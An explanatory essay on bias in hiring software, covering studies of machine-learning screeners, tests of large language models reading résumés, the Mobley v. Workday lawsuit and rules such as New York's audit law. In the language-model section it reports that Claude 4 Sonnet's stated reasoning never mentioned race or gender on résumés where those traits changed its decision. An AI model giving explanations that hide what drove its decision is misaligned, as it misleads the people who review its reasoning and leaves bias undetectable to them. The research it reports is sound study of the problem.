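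But these benefits depend on companies storing every component of a model, including its training data, and making it available for examination and experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues want rules that require this. Without them, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Amazon's engineers found that their hiring software penalized résumés containing a particular word. No one could have found so specific a bias in a roomful of recruiters. But the public learned of it about three years later, and only because people talked to a reporter, Jeffrey Dastin. Critics of hiring software, including Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union, told him that suing over it could be very difficult because applicants might never know that an employer was using it.

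Investigators with full access usually adjust for every recorded difference between applicants and see whether race still matters. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, explain why this can hide bias. In the *Griggs* case, adjusting for diplomas would have made much of the racial gap disappear, even though the diploma requirement caused it.

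Their alternative uses all the available information to estimate how well each person would do, then compares how people from different groups with the same estimate are treated. They tried it on 2.2 million police stops in New York. The usual method showed that officers were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. In hiring, the method would run into the problem in the invented example, because employers see how productive people are only if they hire them.

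### One employer, different designs

Li and colleagues show how much a model's design can matter, even when the employer and target stay the same. They used 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone and hired about 10 percent of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

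The economists trained their models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, and then had them choose from the later applications. The target was whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The first model was of the ordinary kind, called supervised learning, and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The second, which deliberately tried less familiar candidates, added a bonus for being unusual:

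score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* is the list of an applicant's characteristics, and *x̄* and *V* summarise the average and the variation of those characteristics in the training data. The bonus is largest for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data. If two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20 percent, the exploring model picks the one with the rarer background, because that interview would add more information. Both models added the results of their choices to their training data after every 100 applicants, so the bonus for a given background shrinks as examples of it accumulate.

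| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The supervised model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it also cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates by more than half, as critics of hiring software fear. The exploring model kept most of the gain in hiring and more than doubled that share, though nobody had given it a diversity goal. Both models also selected more women than the recruiters did. In Cowgill's experiment, a conventional model increased the hiring of racial minorities, so supervised learning does not always reduce minority representation.

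The 2020 version of *Hiring as Exploration* also tested a supervised model that never updated its training data, which Li and colleagues describe as common practice. About 2 percent of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic, and its estimated hiring rate was 15 percent. The updating model doubled the estimated hiring rate to 30 percent but raised the Black and Hispanic share only to 5 percent. The exploring model had an estimated hiring rate of 25 percent, and 23 percent of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic.

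The 2025 paper also tests Dwork's point about deleting traits. When the economists hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24 to 14 percent, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Asian applicants were the majority, so being Asian had made them look less unusual. With that information hidden, the model gave them larger bonuses for their varied education and work histories. The model also became slightly worse at finding people the company would hire. A supervised model that had to match the make-up of the applicant pool did worse still, with an estimated hiring rate of only about 10 percent, partly because it had to fill its quota from each small batch of applications, however strong or weak.

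These are estimates from old records, and neither model was used to choose whom to interview. The hiring rates in the table assume that people the recruiters passed over would have done as well as similar people they interviewed. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing applicants randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient screeners. Strict screeners did not choose better candidates, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden strengths. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, the company hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those with high exploring scores and 6.3 percent of those with low ones. This gain is much smaller than the one in the table, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference.

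Ajunwa's complaint also applies to what the model was trained to predict, which was hiring. The company's hiring teams graded finalists on technical skills, communication and cultural fit before voting on an offer, so a model that predicts hiring partly predicts who will seem to fit. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among the few hires with usable ratings, those whom recruiters had been most likely to pick on paper were less likely to earn the top rating.

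## Later disputes over who checks the software

Even the supporters of hiring software in Miller's article accepted that hiring would still need human expertise. That could mean having a person make the final choice or notice when the software has gone wrong. Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect people to do either well. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, managers who often overrode the test made worse hires. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners tended to go along with the model's recommendation once they knew it. Cowgill did not plant biased recommendations, though, so the experiment does not show whether the screeners would have objected to one.

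Bias is hard for a reviewer to detect in a single application. If the software gives a woman 62 points but would have given a man with the same résumé 66, the reviewer sees only a plausible résumé and a plausible score. The difference appears only if someone compares a large number of applications or runs the same one twice under different names.

### Language models that read résumés

Testing hiring software by running the same résumé through it twice has become easier since 2015. Employers can now use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. The model works without the employer's hiring records, so an outsider can test it.

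In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models on 111 real IT résumés. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.

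With a short, simple prompt, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

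Any gaps that appeared favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, the opposite of what Amazon's engineers found in their recruiting tool. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Employers therefore can't assume that software will repeat the prejudice they expect, and American law also protects white and male applicants.

Reading the models' explanations would not have helped a recruiter find the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

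Removing names is not enough either. The models also favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They compared the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that tracks race. They then adjusted each activation *v*:

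*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If an applicant's text lies at 5 and the midpoint is 3, the edit moves it back by 2. The edit moves every applicant to the same neutral point on race and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The same method works for gender. It usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5, and it lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

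Karvonen and Marks made these edits only on models whose internals are public. An employer that uses a closed commercial model would have to ask the vendor to make them. The test also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screener would have, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Karvonen and Marks cite a larger study by Jiafu An and colleagues that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 percent. The size of the bias seems to depend heavily on the prompt, so finding no bias in one setting is weak evidence that there is none in another.

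### One vendor and thousands of employers

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another company, but that may not help if both companies use the same software. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a California company, according to its court filings as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system since September 2020, though its AI may have played no part in some of those rejections.

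One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. Workday acquired two others when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch searches past applicants for suitable people.

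Derek Mobley sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system from 2017 onwards and got none of them, although he was qualified. One of the jobs allegedly matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse. Such a degree tended to help applicants in Karvonen and Marks's test, which did not include Workday's software.

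The first complaint failed. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found in January 2024 that it contained too little to show that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law. Mobley then also argued that Workday was acting as the employers' agent.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that argument in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Lin held that this covers a company to which employers have delegated a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool designed to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without employers' knowledge. The employers could not be liable for intentional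 discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, however, allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

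Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is different from intending the harm. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether they could support a case, so Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated. Mobley says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. That suggests automation, but the rejection could also have come from a fixed rule set by the employer.

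### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received the result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. People have to opt in to this kind of collective action.

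Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, that employers choose which features to use, and that the applicants' qualifications varied too much for a single case. Lin replied that a "low" match score could count as a refusal to recommend, and left the two sides to work out the cutoff. In Lin's view, individual qualifications could be considered later, because whether the system disadvantages older people is a question about the applicants as a group. Workday also warned that notices might reach hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not consider that a reason to withhold them. The standard for this first step is low, and Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*, note Workday's response that the decision is only preliminary. In July 2025 Lin refused to exclude people screened with HiredScore's tools, as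 Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports.

In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had said so, and Congress had failed to pass amendments that would have covered applicants explicitly. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March, according to HR Dive (2026), partly because she was persuaded by the longstanding view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Despite the attention the order received, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up its effect in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "not much, carry on". But a win for Workday would have ended the age claim for everyone in the collective. In July,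 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)), so a higher court could still reverse her later.

The March order also dismissed some claims under California law and the disability claim of a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer, but it allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They did, and on 22 June Lin let both sets of claims go ahead. Workday had argued that California law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin looked instead at where Workday allegedly acted. The plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters, and if so, the state's law can apply to that conduct wherever the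 applicant lives.

In the disability claim, the plaintiffs allege that software can use gaps in employment, medical leave or patterns that look like treatment and recovery as proxies for illness. Lin's ruling gives this theory only limited support because, as Elizabeth Underwood points out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday did not argue that the new allegations were insufficient. Workday argued only that the plaintiffs had no permission to add them, and lost. Lin did dismiss a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

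Workday denies all the allegations. It told Reuters, in a report republished by Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), that its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true, it would not settle a disparate impact claim, because a job qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait.

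The applicants have since asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide classes, which could cover millions of people. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday said there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, and called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). After nearly four years, no court has decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

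### Who holds the evidence

To decide whether the software discriminated, someone has to compare how it treated different groups of applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that software could make discrimination easier to find, provided companies kept the data and handed it over, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it.

The plaintiffs first asked for the data on group membership that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday said no such data existed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in its *Discovery Order* (2025). The plaintiffs also wanted the company's internal bias tests and its customers' records of applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege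 protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could tell the public that it tests for bias without having to show the results.

The applicant records belong to the employers under Workday's contracts, so Beeler found that Workday did not control them. The plaintiffs can demand the records from the employers, but some had told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce federal reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show what it knew about any disparities.

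Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias tests so that the results stay privileged. That is understandable advice for a company that expects to be sued, but if every vendor follows it, the best evidence about hiring software will be the hardest for applicants to get. Employers can hardly supervise the software they buy without the vendor's test results and access to their own scoring data, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) suggests that they negotiate for both before they sign.

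The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, but federal enforcement has since weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the guidance the EEOC cited on AI in hiring later disappeared, and that in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistics themselves.

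### Rules that require a check in advance

New York City's Local Law 144 tries to make evidence of bias public before anyone sues. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have it independently audited each year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It does not have to cover age or disability, so a tool could pass and still discriminate on those grounds in the way Mobley alleges. The law also applies only where software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, so employers have a reason to say that their recruiters make the real decision.

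Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills cites a December 2025 state comptroller's audit that criticised the law's enforcement. Under a simpler rule in Connecticut, Mills reports, employers have been unable since October 2026 to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that screen job applications as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign that oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, and the Act mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output. These requirements come closer than New York's law to the human expertise that Miller's sources had in mind. But the EU has postponed them until December 2027, so it is too early to know whether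 the people overseeing hiring software will overrule it when they should.
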